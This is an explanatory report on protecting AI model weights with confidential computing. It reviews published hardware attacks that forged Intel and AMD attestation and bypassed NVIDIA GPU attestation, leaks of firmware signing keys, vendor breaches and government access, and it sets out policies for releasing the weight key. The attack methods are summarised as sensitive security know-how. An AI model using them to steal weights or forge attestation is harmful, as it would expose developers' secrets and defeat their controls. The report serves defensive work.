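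TEE.fail, published in October 2025, worked on machines that a strict rule would accept. When Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who records the memory traffic can see when values repeat and sometimes work out a secret the processor is using. CyberInsider reports that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built the recording equipment for under $1,000, partly from second-hand components.

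The attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot, and must also control the host's operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The researchers recovered keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying these included "secret attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status". On Intel, they obtained a complete PCK, the server's device key.

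AMD's newer chips have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of a virtual machine's memory. It didn't prevent the attack, because the device on the memory module reads memory traffic without going through the hypervisor.

The same experiment defeated GPU attestation. The researchers used the extracted CPU keys to run AI workloads that appeared to have NVIDIA's hardware protection but had none. They didn't need a key from the GPU, because an attacker with a stolen CPU key can fake the confidential virtual machine that requests the GPU's report. A developer that encrypted weights for an NVIDIA GPU would therefore have lost them, even though NVIDIA's own engineering was not the weak point.

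Vendors generally treat physical attacks as out of scope for this hardware. Shen and Qin cite AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP for this position, and add that AMD has fixed some of the memory attacks anyway. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a server in a guarded building, but attestation can't show where a server is. A developer can exclude them only if it has some other way to know where its machines are and who can reach them.

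TEE.fail only reads memory traffic, but DDRop changes it by making selected writes to memory disappear. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026), a paper by researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, describes a circuit board that does this, with parts costing $159. The old data stays where it was and still decrypts correctly. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption doesn't protect against this because it doesn't record which version of the data is current.

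On Intel TDX, the researchers used missing writes to gain control of the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can reach. They then did two things that correspond to the two kinds of failure a developer has to consider:

- They switched on debugging for somebody else's confidential virtual machine. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The host could then read the machine's memory through Intel's own debugging interface and restore the original setting afterwards, so the attestation status never changed.
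- They started a virtual machine of their own and gave it the launch measurement of a legitimate one. Intel's software then produced a valid report with the false measurement.

TDX has an optional integrity mode that would have prevented the debugging attack but not the false measurement, because for the false measurement the attackers tampered only with their own virtual machine. The false measurement is more serious for model weights, because a key release service would accept it and send the data key.

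De Meulemeester and colleagues also interfered with AMD's confidential virtual machines, but they report forged attestation only for Intel. They told both companies in advance.

Earlier equipment for this type of memory was bulky and worked only if the attacker slowed the memory down, which an operator might notice. The DDRop board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, and the attacker can then do everything else in software without another visit. The researchers suggest that a technician could install it, somebody could hide it in a server before delivery, or a government could compel access. They have published the design, so an attacker wouldn't have to repeat the research.

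### Mior and SKYFALL

Two attacks published in November 2026 need no such device. In one, called Mior, a team at ETH Zurich forged AMD attestation reports on a current Zen 5 server chip, the EPYC 9135. When a server starts, AMD's Secure Processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team diverted those writes to a graphics card it controlled, so startup finished normally while part of the real table stayed unprotected. The team could then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. It could also give a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent the attack.

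The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, as well as a device such as a graphics card. *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, which is fair for a server that runs AI models, because it already has suitable cards. AMD's security model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so AMD can't dismiss this attack the way it can dismiss a probe on the memory bus.

The cause is a design that predates confidential computing. As *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains, the BIOS and hypervisor configure the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. AMD designed this network when both were trusted software. SEV-SNP stopped trusting them but still lets them change many of the settings, and the Secure Processor relies on its messages arriving where it sent them. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde had already exploited this reliance to forge reports. AMD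 fixed that flaw, but Mior got around the fix using a different method. More attacks of this kind seem likely, because the network has too many settings for anyone to test every combination.

SKYFALL, an attack from ETH Zurich and Google, needs only control of the hypervisor. It lets the host read data that a virtual machine has left in the processor's cache, but it doesn't forge attestation reports. The team recovered a disk encryption key, the kind of key a loader uses to decrypt model weights, from a test machine. They had changed the machine's kernel to pause while the key was in use. In a real attack, the hypervisor would have to stop the machine at the right moment, which the team says an existing technique allows. The team also recovered decrypted microcode patches, another part of AMD's closed code that outsiders may now study.

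AMD dates its first fixes for both attacks to August 12, 2026. The Hacker News reported that AMD planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware in November for SKYFALL and in December for Mior. The public therefore learned how Mior works before server makers could ship the complete fix.

### What the researchers took, and what they couldn't

The table lists the secrets involved in each attack. A "shared" secret is one that AMD or Intel put in many chips.

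| Attack | Access needed | Result | Secrets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntrySign | Administrator rights on the host | Unauthorised microcode on AMD chips | The shared key for checking microcode |
| Milan seed extraction | Control of the host's software and firmware storage | Valid reports for any firmware version | One chip's root seed and the shared boot key |
| Intel fuse keys | Physical access to a poorly configured machine | Root keys for SGX on Gemini Lake | One chip's fuse keys and the Global Wrapping Key |
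| TEE.fail | Brief physical access and control of the host | Valid Intel quotes and a way past GPU attestation | One machine's device key |
| DDRop | Brief physical access and control of the host | On TDX, memory contents and false measurements in valid reports | None |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | Memory contents and false measurements in valid AMD reports | None |
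| SKYFALL | Control of the hypervisor | Data from a running virtual machine | Keys belonging to the customer |

Researchers have repeatedly obtained the keys of individual chips, through software on AMD's Milan processors and through physical access on Intel's servers. None of them obtained a vendor's root key or the private key it uses to sign firmware. Google's team found an attack that doesn't need AMD's signing key, and Shen and Qin replaced the public key used to check AMD's signatures.

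This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the chips studied don't need to contain the vendor's private keys. Taking a processor apart therefore can't show whether the vendor keeps those keys safe.

The shared secrets don't appear in the vendors' certificate documents, and a developer who listed only signing keys and device keys would have missed them. Yet for anyone with administrator rights on an unpatched AMD server, knowing the shared microcode key was as good as having AMD's signing key. A developer should ask each vendor which checks in its chips still depend on a secret that every chip contains.

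DDRop and Mior also show that an attacker can forge a report without having a key, by getting the processor to sign a measurement the attacker chose. In both attacks the chip's signing key stayed secret and the vendor's certificates were genuine, so even perfect key protection wouldn't have prevented them.

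## Weigh the record of leaked signing keys and breached vendors

The evidence on how well Intel, AMD and NVIDIA guard their private keys comes from leaks and break-ins. There are many reports of leaked "Intel" keys, but most of those keys belonged to companies that make computers or their startup firmware, and can't be used to sign an attestation report. There is much less evidence about the chip vendors themselves, and it includes no publicly known theft of an attestation root key.

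### What the leaked boot keys control

Several of the leaked keys belong to Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's startup firmware before running it. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, trace the leaks for the firmware security company Binarly. Matrosov and Pagani's slides for a talk of the same name list the parts of the check, which works roughly like this:

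1. The processor runs a small program that Intel has signed.
2. That program checks the key manifest, a file that the computer's maker has signed. A hash in the machine's fuses identifies the right file.
3. The key manifest identifies another of the maker's keys, which signs the boot policy manifest.
4. The program uses the boot policy manifest to check the first block of startup firmware.

Only the first step depends on Intel's signature. The machine's maker controls the keys for the two manifests, and anyone who steals those keys can sign malicious startup firmware that the machine will accept.

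Secure Boot is a separate, later check that determines whether the startup firmware loads an operating system. Its top-level key, the platform key, controls who may change the lists of trusted and banned software. An attacker with the private half of that key can add their own software to the trusted list. Servers with AMD processors also use Secure Boot, whereas Boot Guard exists only on Intel's.

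Neither key is part of the attestation certificate chains. An Intel quote depends on the PCK and an AMD report on the VCEK, and computer makers don't have either of those. Intel and AMD also designed their confidential virtual machines to withstand malicious startup firmware on the host. Each virtual machine has its own startup firmware, which the launch measurement covers, so changing the host's firmware doesn't change the virtual machine's.

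The leaks still matter because those designs have flaws. Mior requires control of the BIOS, and extracting Milan's root seeds requires rewriting the server's firmware storage. Most of the other published attacks require control of the host's operating system or hypervisor, which malicious startup firmware can provide. Leaked Boot Guard keys wouldn't help an attacker against an AMD server. But AMD has a similar feature that ties a processor to a motherboard maker's keys, and those keys could leak in the same ways.

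A cloud provider's administrators gain little from a leaked boot key because they already control the host. The key is more useful to an outsider who has broken into a server and wants to stay there. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, an attacker who can write to the machine's flash memory could use leaked Boot Guard keys to gain persistent and stealthy control. Reinstalling the operating system wouldn't remove the attacker.

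### How the keys got out

In October 2022, someone using the name LCFCASD published six gigabytes of files for Intel's Alder Lake processors on GitHub. The files included Intel's reference firmware, code from the firmware supplier Insyde and Lenovo's own version. They also included private keys used in products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel, which sold boards and complete computers that also needed boot keys. Matrosov and Pagani say it is still unclear whether the leak was a mistake or an attack.

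A ransomware group called Money Message broke into the motherboard maker MSI around April 2023, stole its keys, and released 1.5 terabytes of data, including firmware source code and production databases. One of the stolen keys had the misleading name "Intel OEM key" (an OEM is a company that builds computers). Matrosov and Pagani list it with other keys for handling firmware. It affected devices from several manufacturers, so the break-in at MSI could expose other companies' customers.

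Clevo, which makes laptops and firmware for other brands, exposed two Boot Guard private keys by including them in a program in a firmware update package. Some files in the package held the keys unencrypted. A forum user noticed, and Binarly confirmed the finding in early 2025. Binarly found 15 firmware images that used the keys. Its blog post says all 15 were for Gigabyte devices, but Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) lists 12 for Gigabyte, one for an XPG laptop and two for unnamed notebooks. The newest image dates from February 2025.

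PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in July 2024, arose because many computer makers shipped products with test platform keys. The keys, labelled "DO NOT TRUST", came in sample firmware from the supplier AMI, and the makers were supposed to replace them with their own. *PKfail* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2024) reports that the private half of one such key appeared on GitHub in January 2023, in a leak of firmware from AAeon, a maker of industrial computers. The owner deleted the files in May, and AMI had the remaining copies removed in June, but the Internet Archive had saved a copy in April.

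| Leak | Keys | What Binarly found affected |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Lake, 2022 | Five Boot Guard keys and one for a sensor controller | 47 products |
| MSI, 2023 | Four Boot Guard keys | 116 MSI devices |
| | 27 keys for signing firmware images | 57 MSI products |
| | One "Intel OEM key" | 14 devices from several makers |
| PKfail, 2024 | 22 test platform keys, at least one of them with a leaked private half | About 10% of 80,000 firmware images |
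| Clevo, 2025 | Two Boot Guard keys | 15 firmware images |

These numbers are minimums because they come from Binarly's own collection of firmware, and they count device models or firmware images, not individual machines. Many of the devices are laptops and desktops that no developer would use to serve a large AI model. CERT/CC lists Intel's products as unaffected by the Clevo leak, and Google told CERT/CC that Google's cloud infrastructure doesn't use that firmware. Of the vendors listed, Supermicro should concern a developer most because it builds GPU servers.

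### How long leaked keys stay in new firmware

Matrosov and Pagani scanned firmware released between 2020 and 2025 for the leaked Boot Guard keys. The share of firmware using them peaked around 2023, when the MSI and Alder Lake keys were becoming public, but some firmware released in 2025 still used keys from those leaks. A maker can't easily move an existing computer model to a new key, because each machine's fuses contain a hash that ties the machine to the old key. The maker has to either keep signing updates with a key it knows criminals have or stop updating the machine.

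Platform keys are easier to replace because they aren't in the fuses. The share of devices in which Binarly found test keys was growing just before it disclosed PKfail, and the number fell sharply afterward. By May 2025 it had detected no affected devices released that year, and in October it reported almost none. But the industry had kept shipping the keys for eight years after a public report of the same problem in 2016.

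Older machines remain exposed until their owners update them. Binarly set up a website where people can check firmware for untrusted platform keys. Users had uploaded 13,125 firmware images by October 2025, and 1,380 (10.5%) contained such a key. The devices included servers, cash machines and voting machines. People who suspect a problem are more likely to upload a file, so the 10.5% isn't an estimate for all computers.

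Binarly also found a test key on some Supermicro servers, in the controller that administrators use to manage a server remotely. The controller's bootloader was signed with a key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Supermicro rejected the report, saying that the key hadn't leaked and that it guarded the key as carefully as its production keys. Binarly agrees that the key hasn't leaked but doubts that it is guarded as carefully, partly because Supermicro's production certificate appears to come from a hardware security module and the test certificate doesn't. Months later, Supermicro's newest firmware still used the test key. The dispute matters because this controller lets an administrator rewrite a Milan server's startup firmware remotely.

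One of Binarly's findings concerns Intel's own signing of a small module that checks some of a computer's most privileged code. Of 21,610 firmware images containing the module, over 67% had an expired certificate. Devices released from 2019 to December 2024 also shipped with a version whose certificate came from Intel's debugging authority instead of its production one. Binarly found almost no difference between what the debugging version and the closest normal one did, and didn't consider either problem a security flaw. The problems are a sign of untidy certificate management in a product made by several companies, but weak evidence about how Intel guards a root key.

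Most of these failures came from carelessness by computer makers. They copied private keys into source code and update packages, and Matrosov and Pagani found some of the keys encrypted only with easily guessed passwords. These failures don't show that the chip vendors are equally careless. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have far more at stake in a root key than a laptop maker has in the key for one laptop model, and Intel says it uses hardware security modules.

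### Break-ins and dishonest staff at the chip vendors

The most relevant theft from a chip vendor occurred in February 2022, when an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network. NVIDIA confirmed that the intruders had taken employees' credentials and proprietary information. The stolen material included two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software, along with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them under an exception for older certificates. Criminals soon used them to make malware look like NVIDIA's software.

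GPUs don't use these certificates to check firmware, and the certificates aren't in the chain that supports a GPU's attestation report, so the theft didn't let anyone forge one. But NVIDIA had left two private signing keys where intruders could copy them, which a hardware security module would have prevented. Expired keys may have received less care than current ones. A month after the theft, NVIDIA announced Hopper, its first GPU generation with confidential computing. Nobody outside the company knows how much the intruders learned about Hopper's design.

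AMD's known incidents are less serious. In June 2022, the group RansomHouse claimed to have 450 gigabytes of AMD's data, and AMD said it was investigating. In June 2024, after a criminal offered AMD data for sale, the company said somebody had accessed a limited amount of information about product assembly on a supplier's website. Neither statement mentioned signing keys.

The clearest case at Intel came in August 2020, when about 20 gigabytes of its confidential technical documents appeared online. Intel said they seemed to come from a website it runs for customers and partners, and that it believed someone with access had downloaded and shared them.

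Employees have taken files from these companies too. An Intel engineer, Biswamohan Pani, downloaded confidential design documents in 2008 after accepting a job at AMD, and received a three-year prison sentence in 2012. Prosecutors didn't accuse AMD of asking for the files. In 2013 AMD sued several former managers, alleging that they took more than 100,000 files when they left for NVIDIA. In 2025 Intel sued a former engineer, Jinfeng Luo, alleging that he copied about 18,000 files shortly before his employment ended. According to Intel, its controls had stopped an earlier attempt to copy files to an external drive.

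None of these people is known to have taken a signing key. Someone who can download thousands of design documents still can't download a key from a working hardware security module. An employee who is allowed to request signatures is a greater risk, because the module will sign malicious firmware as well as genuine firmware. The only trace would be an extra entry in a log that the vendor's customers never see.

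### What the lack of a known root key theft shows

No theft of a root key from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA is publicly known, which is some evidence that none has happened. Extortion groups publish what they steal, and a root key would attract enormous attention. All three companies are also listed in the United States, where securities rules since December 2023 have generally required listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. It is therefore unlikely that a criminal gang took a root key and the vendor kept quiet for years.

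The public record of leaks and breaches reveals much less about thefts by spy agencies. An agency that had stolen a root key would want to keep the theft secret and would benefit most from using the key rarely. A customer who received a forged attestation report would see valid signatures. The vendor might not know about the theft either. US securities rules don't require companies to report attacks they haven't discovered or to disclose technical details about an attack, and the attorney general can let a company delay disclosure on national security grounds.

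PKfail shows that even a published key can go unnoticed. The leaked platform key was on GitHub for months, marked as untrusted, and Binarly's public warning came about 18 months after it appeared. Binarly found the key by accident while adding a feature to its own product. No one would have had the same chance to find a root key held on a spy agency's server.

A developer can therefore assume that a stolen root key is unlikely to be widely available, but it shouldn't take the lack of reports as evidence that no capable state has stolen one. The best guide to that risk is what happened to other companies that held secrets for their customers' devices.

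### RSA and the seeds of its customers' tokens

RSA made and sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new six-digit code at regular intervals. Each token calculates its codes from a secret seed, and the customer's server uses a copy of the seed to check them. RSA also kept copies of the seeds. Similarly, Intel stores platform keys after direct registration, and AMD probably keeps secrets from which it can derive VCEKs.

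In March 2011, RSA (2011) told customers that attackers had extracted unspecified information related to SecurID from its systems. RSA said it was confident that the data "does not enable a successful direct attack" on its customers, but that attackers might use it to make the product less effective as part of a broader attack. According to eWEEK's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*, the intruders got in with a phishing email that exploited a then-unknown flaw in Adobe software.

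The broader attack hit the defence contractor Lockheed Martin within weeks. ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) quotes RSA's chairman saying the company confirmed the connection on June 2, about eleven weeks after its first letter. Lockheed reportedly lost no information. RSA offered new tokens to customers concerned about protecting intellectual property and corporate networks. Its chairman told Fox News, in *SecurIDs Come Under Siege*, that it would provide monitoring and replacements "for virtually every customer we have".

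RSA's first statement may have been accurate in a narrow sense. A thief with a seed still had to work out which employee had the token and learn that person's PIN, just as a thief with a chip's key still needs the encrypted weights. Lockheed's attackers evidently had enough of the other information to attempt an attack. If a chip vendor announces that stolen information can't be used alone, a developer should remember that a well-resourced attacker may already have the rest.

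The letter also left customers unable to judge their own risk. In *RSA Breach Fallout* (2011), written before RSA confirmed the connection with Lockheed, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin said the incident showed the danger of companies not being open about such breaches. A fuller account came only in 2021, when former RSA employees whose ten-year confidentiality agreements had expired told *Wired* that the intruders had stolen seeds from the server where RSA stored them. RSA could send its customers new tokens, but AMD and Intel can't replace the secret in a processor's fuses, so a similar theft could force customers to replace their processors.

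### Gemalto and keys on the move

Gemalto made SIM cards, each containing a secret key shared with the customer's phone network. In February 2015, The Intercept published documents from the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden describing a joint operation in 2010 by American and British spy agencies to steal these keys. According to the documents, the agencies searched the emails of people at Gemalto and the phone companies for files of keys sent between the two. A few email accounts yielded tens of thousands of keys in two weeks. According to one slide, the agencies had access to Gemalto's entire network.

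Gemalto investigated and responded within six days. It said it had detected sophisticated intrusions in 2010 and 2011 and had reasonable grounds to believe that the operation probably happened. But it said the intruders reached only its office networks and couldn't have stolen keys on a massive scale, because by 2010 it used a secure transfer system with most customers. Security researchers doubted that a company could rule out so much about a five-year-old attack so quickly. The documents describe what the agencies believed they had achieved, and Gemalto had a commercial interest in reassuring its customers, so neither account establishes how many keys were stolen.

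According to both accounts, the weak point was the transfer of keys. Gemalto and its customers sent copies over ordinary channels, so the agencies didn't have to break into the system that generated them. Chip vendors also have transfers to protect. Intel's planned key service would deliver keys to other hardware makers' factories, according to Cabre and colleagues, and AMD sends the secrets behind VLEKs to cloud providers. Neither company gives customers enough detail to check every step.

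Gemalto's customers also learned of the operation only because Snowden leaked the documents. Gemalto had noticed intrusions at the time but didn't know who the intruders were or that they were after keys.

### How the HDCP master key became public

HDCP is Intel's system for encrypting video on its way from a source, such as a disc player, to a television. It looks like the closest precedent, because Cabre and colleagues describe the Intel subsidiary that licenses it, Digital Content Protection LLC, as the parent of Intel's key generation facility. In September 2010, somebody published HDCP's master key online, and two days after the first reports, Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone with that key could create working keys for new devices, so revoking old ones no longer helped. *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, from Princeton's CITP, called HDCP "a dead letter" for security.

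The likeliest explanation, however, doesn't involve a break-in. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, had shown in 2001 how to calculate the master key from the keys of ordinary devices. Each device A has a public list of 40 bits, v_A, and a private list of 40 numbers, u_A. When two devices connect, each combines its own private list with the other's public one, and they arrive at the same secret:

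K = v_A · u_B = v_B · u_A (mod 2⁵⁶)

For this to work, the licensing company has to calculate every private list from the public one using the same secret table S, which has 40 rows and 40 columns:

u = S v

The master key, S, contains 1,600 unknown numbers. Each device whose private list an attacker extracts supplies 40 simple equations about them, so 40 devices with sufficiently different public lists supply the 1,600 equations needed to find S, which an ordinary computer can solve in seconds. In the paper's simulations, 40 random devices were enough 29.5% of the time and 50 were enough 99.9% of the time. An attacker didn't have to open any devices, because manufacturers could buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000.

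When the HDCP master key appeared in 2010, an Intel spokesman said the company was investigating how somebody had obtained or determined it (Prince 2010, *Intel Investigating HDCP Master Key Exposure*). Intel later said it believed the key had been reverse-engineered, not leaked. Researchers at Stony Brook University then showed that this was practical by extracting the private keys from 41 monitors, using cheap equipment and causing no visible damage, and calculating the master key. Nobody has publicly identified who posted the key, so an inside leak remains possible, but there is no evidence of one.

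HDCP is therefore poor evidence that Intel's key generation facility can't protect secrets. HDCP's weakness also doesn't apply to attestation, because Intel and AMD give each processor its own random secret, and no common table connects these secrets. An attacker who extracted the secrets of 40 server chips would have only those chips' keys. Studying any number of signatures also doesn't reveal a root key if the vendor generated and used the key properly.

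The case gives some evidence of how Intel weighed a known flaw against cost. Crosby and colleagues learned from HDCP's designers that they had wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, too small for the usual cryptographic methods. Intel and the licensing company commented on the paper before publication, so they knew about the flaw by 2001. Intel redesigned HDCP with standard cryptography in 2008 but kept releasing revisions of the first version until 2009. That may have been reasonable for protecting films, since pirates had other ways to copy a disc. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reports that Intel expected the system to carry on as before and would rely on lawsuits against makers of unlicensed devices, but a developer couldn't rely on lawsuits to recover stolen weights.

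### Pressure from governments

A government may not need to steal a key if it can order the vendor to hand it over or use it. American courts have considered both kinds of order. In 2013, the government obtained orders requiring Lavabit, a small email company, to hand over the private key that protected all its customers' connections. Its owner eventually complied, closed the company, and for a time couldn't legally explain why. In 2014, an appeals court upheld a contempt ruling against him without deciding whether the government could always demand such a key.

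In 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. A different judge had rejected a similar request in New York. Courts have not settled whether they could make AMD sign malicious firmware, but the Apple case shows that the government has asked a company for something comparable. It also shows that a large company may fight such a request in public, though the public might never learn of a secret order.

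Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so these powers worry some developers more than others. The US government could approach an American developer directly, which would usually be simpler than tampering with its processors. A developer elsewhere that wants to keep its weights from the US government would rely on companies that American courts can command. In 2025, the US government also agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, although a shareholding gives it no access to signing keys. Other governments have some leverage too, since all three vendors employ people in many countries.

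There is one documented case of an intelligence agency having a formal role in key management at an Intel subsidiary. According to Crosby and colleagues, the HDCP licence let the company revoke a device's key if the private key had leaked or if the National Security Agency requested it. Revocation would only have stopped the device from receiving protected video, and it didn't give the agency anyone's secrets. There is no sign of a similar clause for attestation keys, but it would be reasonable to ask vendors whether any agency can request changes to their revocation lists.

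The most prominent recent accusation came in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims that NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, but it published no technical evidence. NVIDIA replied that its GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't have them, partly because criminals could find and use them. China had reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, and NVIDIA had sales to protect. Some American lawmakers were also proposing to require location checks in exported AI chips, which made the accusation easier to believe but wasn't evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

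In October 2024, a Chinese industry association accused Intel of building in backdoors for the National Security Agency, and Intel rejected the claim. The best technical evidence about Intel comes from Positive Technologies, the Russian company behind PT SWARM. In 2017 it found an undocumented setting that turns off most of Intel's management engine early in startup. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for customers in a US government security programme. So Intel did build an undocumented feature for a government, but the feature disables code that an attacker might exploit. PT SWARM later alleged that the same engine contains a backdoor, but this is still only an inference.

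The US Treasury sanctioned Positive Technologies in 2021 for allegedly supporting Russian intelligence, which the company denies. The sanctions are a reason to check its interpretations carefully, but Intel has confirmed or not disputed much of its technical work, and others can test its published findings.

No public evidence shows that a government has obtained an attestation key from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, or made one of them sign harmful firmware. The vendors' denials aren't strong evidence that this hasn't happened, because a company under a secrecy order might have to say the same thing. Even if a serious flaw is found, it might be unclear whether it was deliberate. The published example key behind EntrySign would have made an excellent backdoor, but using it could also have been an ordinary engineering mistake.

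## Set the conditions for releasing the weight key

A developer usually can't tell whether a vendor's key has been stolen, but it can decide what else a machine must prove before receiving the data key for the weights. The eight rules below start with checks on the attestation report, which a stolen vendor key can defeat, and move towards checks that don't involve the vendor.

| Rule | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
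|---|---|---|
| Minimum security versions | Machines with flaws that the vendor has fixed | Unknown flaws, or a key taken from an updated machine |
| Debug mode off | Machines that start with memory open to the host | A host that switches debugging on later, as in DDRop |
| Expected measurements | A genuine chip running somebody else's program | A forged report, which can contain any measurement |
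| Enrolled chips only | A key taken from a chip outside the fleet | A key taken from a chip in the fleet |
| CPU and GPU evidence together | Sending weights to an unprotected GPU | A forged CPU report combined with a genuine GPU's report |
| Stored copies of vendor certificates and reference values | False vendor data sent to a single verifier | A harmful update that the vendor publishes to everyone |
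| A second credential from the developer | Forgery by someone who has only the vendor's secrets | Someone who controls an enrolled server |
| Limits on where requests come from | Requests from outside the fleet's network | Requests from an accomplice inside it |

### Check what the report contains

The first three rules take almost no effort to apply, but it is easy to write a policy that omits them. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example in which an Intel service releases the key to a small encrypted model. According to the text, the policy requires up-to-date firmware, but the printed policy sets that requirement to "false". The policy also lists no measurement, so as printed it would apparently accept any TDX machine, whatever program it was running. The example is a demonstration and the draft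 may change, but a developer could easily copy it. Before relying on a policy, the developer should test it with attestation reports it should reject.

The policy should refuse all of AMD's Milan chips, because a minimum version requirement doesn't protect against someone who has extracted a Milan chip's root seed. That person can make the chip's reports show any version.

A high version number also doesn't prove that a report is genuine. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified as "UpToDate", Intel's highest status. A measurement check would have rejected that quote, but the researchers could just as easily have forged one with the right measurement.

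The verifier is a target because it reads data that an attacker may have written. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, point out that verifiers often read this data with large C and C++ libraries, and that a bug in the code for one type of chip can compromise the checks for all of them. They run the code for each type of chip in a sandbox to prevent this. A developer with a uniform fleet can also remove support for chips it doesn't own. Keeping the data key in a separate system with its own release policy, as Bartock and colleagues do, also helps, because an attacker who takes over the verifier still has to pass another check.

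### Enrol chips by identifier and by public key

The developer enrols each chip by adding its identifier to a list before the chip handles any weights, and the service refuses requests from chips that aren't on the list. AMD's attestation reports contain a chip identifier, and Intel's PCK certificates contain a platform identifier. Sakurai recommends validating the vendor's signature before recording either one. The owner of a new Intel server can also reset its platform keys before enrolling it, so that a key extracted before delivery no longer works, but AMD's root seed can't be reset.

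A list of approved chip identifiers stops an attacker who has extracted a key from their own server, because that server's chip isn't on the list. The developer can also remove a compromised chip from the list without waiting for the vendor. This is particularly useful with AMD, whose revocation list may not be able to exclude a single chip.

However, someone with AMD's root key can get around the list by certifying their own key under an enrolled chip's identifier. The service will then release the data key, because the list only specifies which chips are acceptable, and whoever holds the root key still decides which key belongs to each chip.

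The service can close this gap by also recording each chip's public key. The false certificate contains a different public key, so the service refuses it even though AMD's signature is valid. For this to work, the policy has to refuse reports signed with a VLEK, which belongs to a cloud provider rather than a single chip.

CPU keys change with security updates, so the developer has to enrol every CPU again after each update. Sakurai rejected public keys for this reason. TEE Anchor's certificates have a field for the public key, but the verifier ignores it.

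Enrolling again also gives an attacker an opening if the developer's software accepts any new key with a valid vendor certificate. Someone with the root key could then wait for the next update and enroll a key of their own. The developer should instead get the new public key from the server over a management network and compare it with a certificate fetched directly from the vendor. Having the old key sign the new one is riskier, because vendors often issue these updates to fix a flaw in the old firmware, and that flaw may have exposed the old key.

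GPUs are easier to enrol. NVIDIA's device identity key never changes, so the developer has to record it only once.

Neither method helps if the attacker knows the chip's root seed, because they can use it to calculate the private key that matches the recorded public key, and can do so again after every update.

### Link the CPU and GPU, and keep copies of vendor data

NVIDIA's reference design for protecting proprietary models combines CPU and GPU evidence before it releases a model's key, according to *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026). The CPU and GPU reports have to describe the same machine. The loader can ensure this by requesting the GPU's report with a fresh random number, then including a hash of that report in the data that the CPU signs.

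TEE.fail showed that an attacker who can forge the CPU's report can also forge this link. Enrolling GPUs makes the forgery harder to use because the attacker then needs a fresh report from one of the fleet's own GPUs, which normally requires access to a server in the fleet.

It is safer for the developer to keep using its stored copy of the vendor's reference values until somebody has reviewed the new one, but using an old copy of a revocation list is dangerous. The TEE.fail researchers offered a bot that produced forged quotes, along with a sample verification tool. According to a notice on Intel's forum, the tool used a stored revocation list and would keep accepting the forged quotes. To reject them, verifiers needed a list dated after the afternoon of November 9, 2025, twelve days after the attack became public. A service should therefore set a maximum age for revocation lists and stop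 releasing keys when its copy is older, even though a long outage at the vendor would then prevent servers from starting.

### Issue a credential that the CPU vendor can't derive

If an attacker may know a chip's secret, the server needs a second secret that the CPU vendor never had. Some recent schemes for proving who owns a server don't provide one.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The owner or another fleet manager, rather than Intel, signs the statement. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and each operation takes less than 10 milliseconds. A developer that rents servers could use such statements to check whose data centre a machine is in.

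But both schemes endorse an identifier, and the endorsement isn't secret, so someone with the vendor's root key could put the same identifier in a false certificate and present the genuine endorsement with it. Endorsements can also remain valid after they stop being accurate. Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke them, so a server sold after one year could keep a valid endorsement for another four. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods.

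A private key in separate hardware gives better protection. Many servers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security component that can sign with a key without revealing it. The developer can certify that key when installing the server, then require every request to include a signature made with it. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a related design that combines the chip manufacturer's root of trust with one from the data centre's operator. The TPM should be a separate chip, because some processors provide a TPM in their own firmware, and that TPM could fail along with the rest of the processor.

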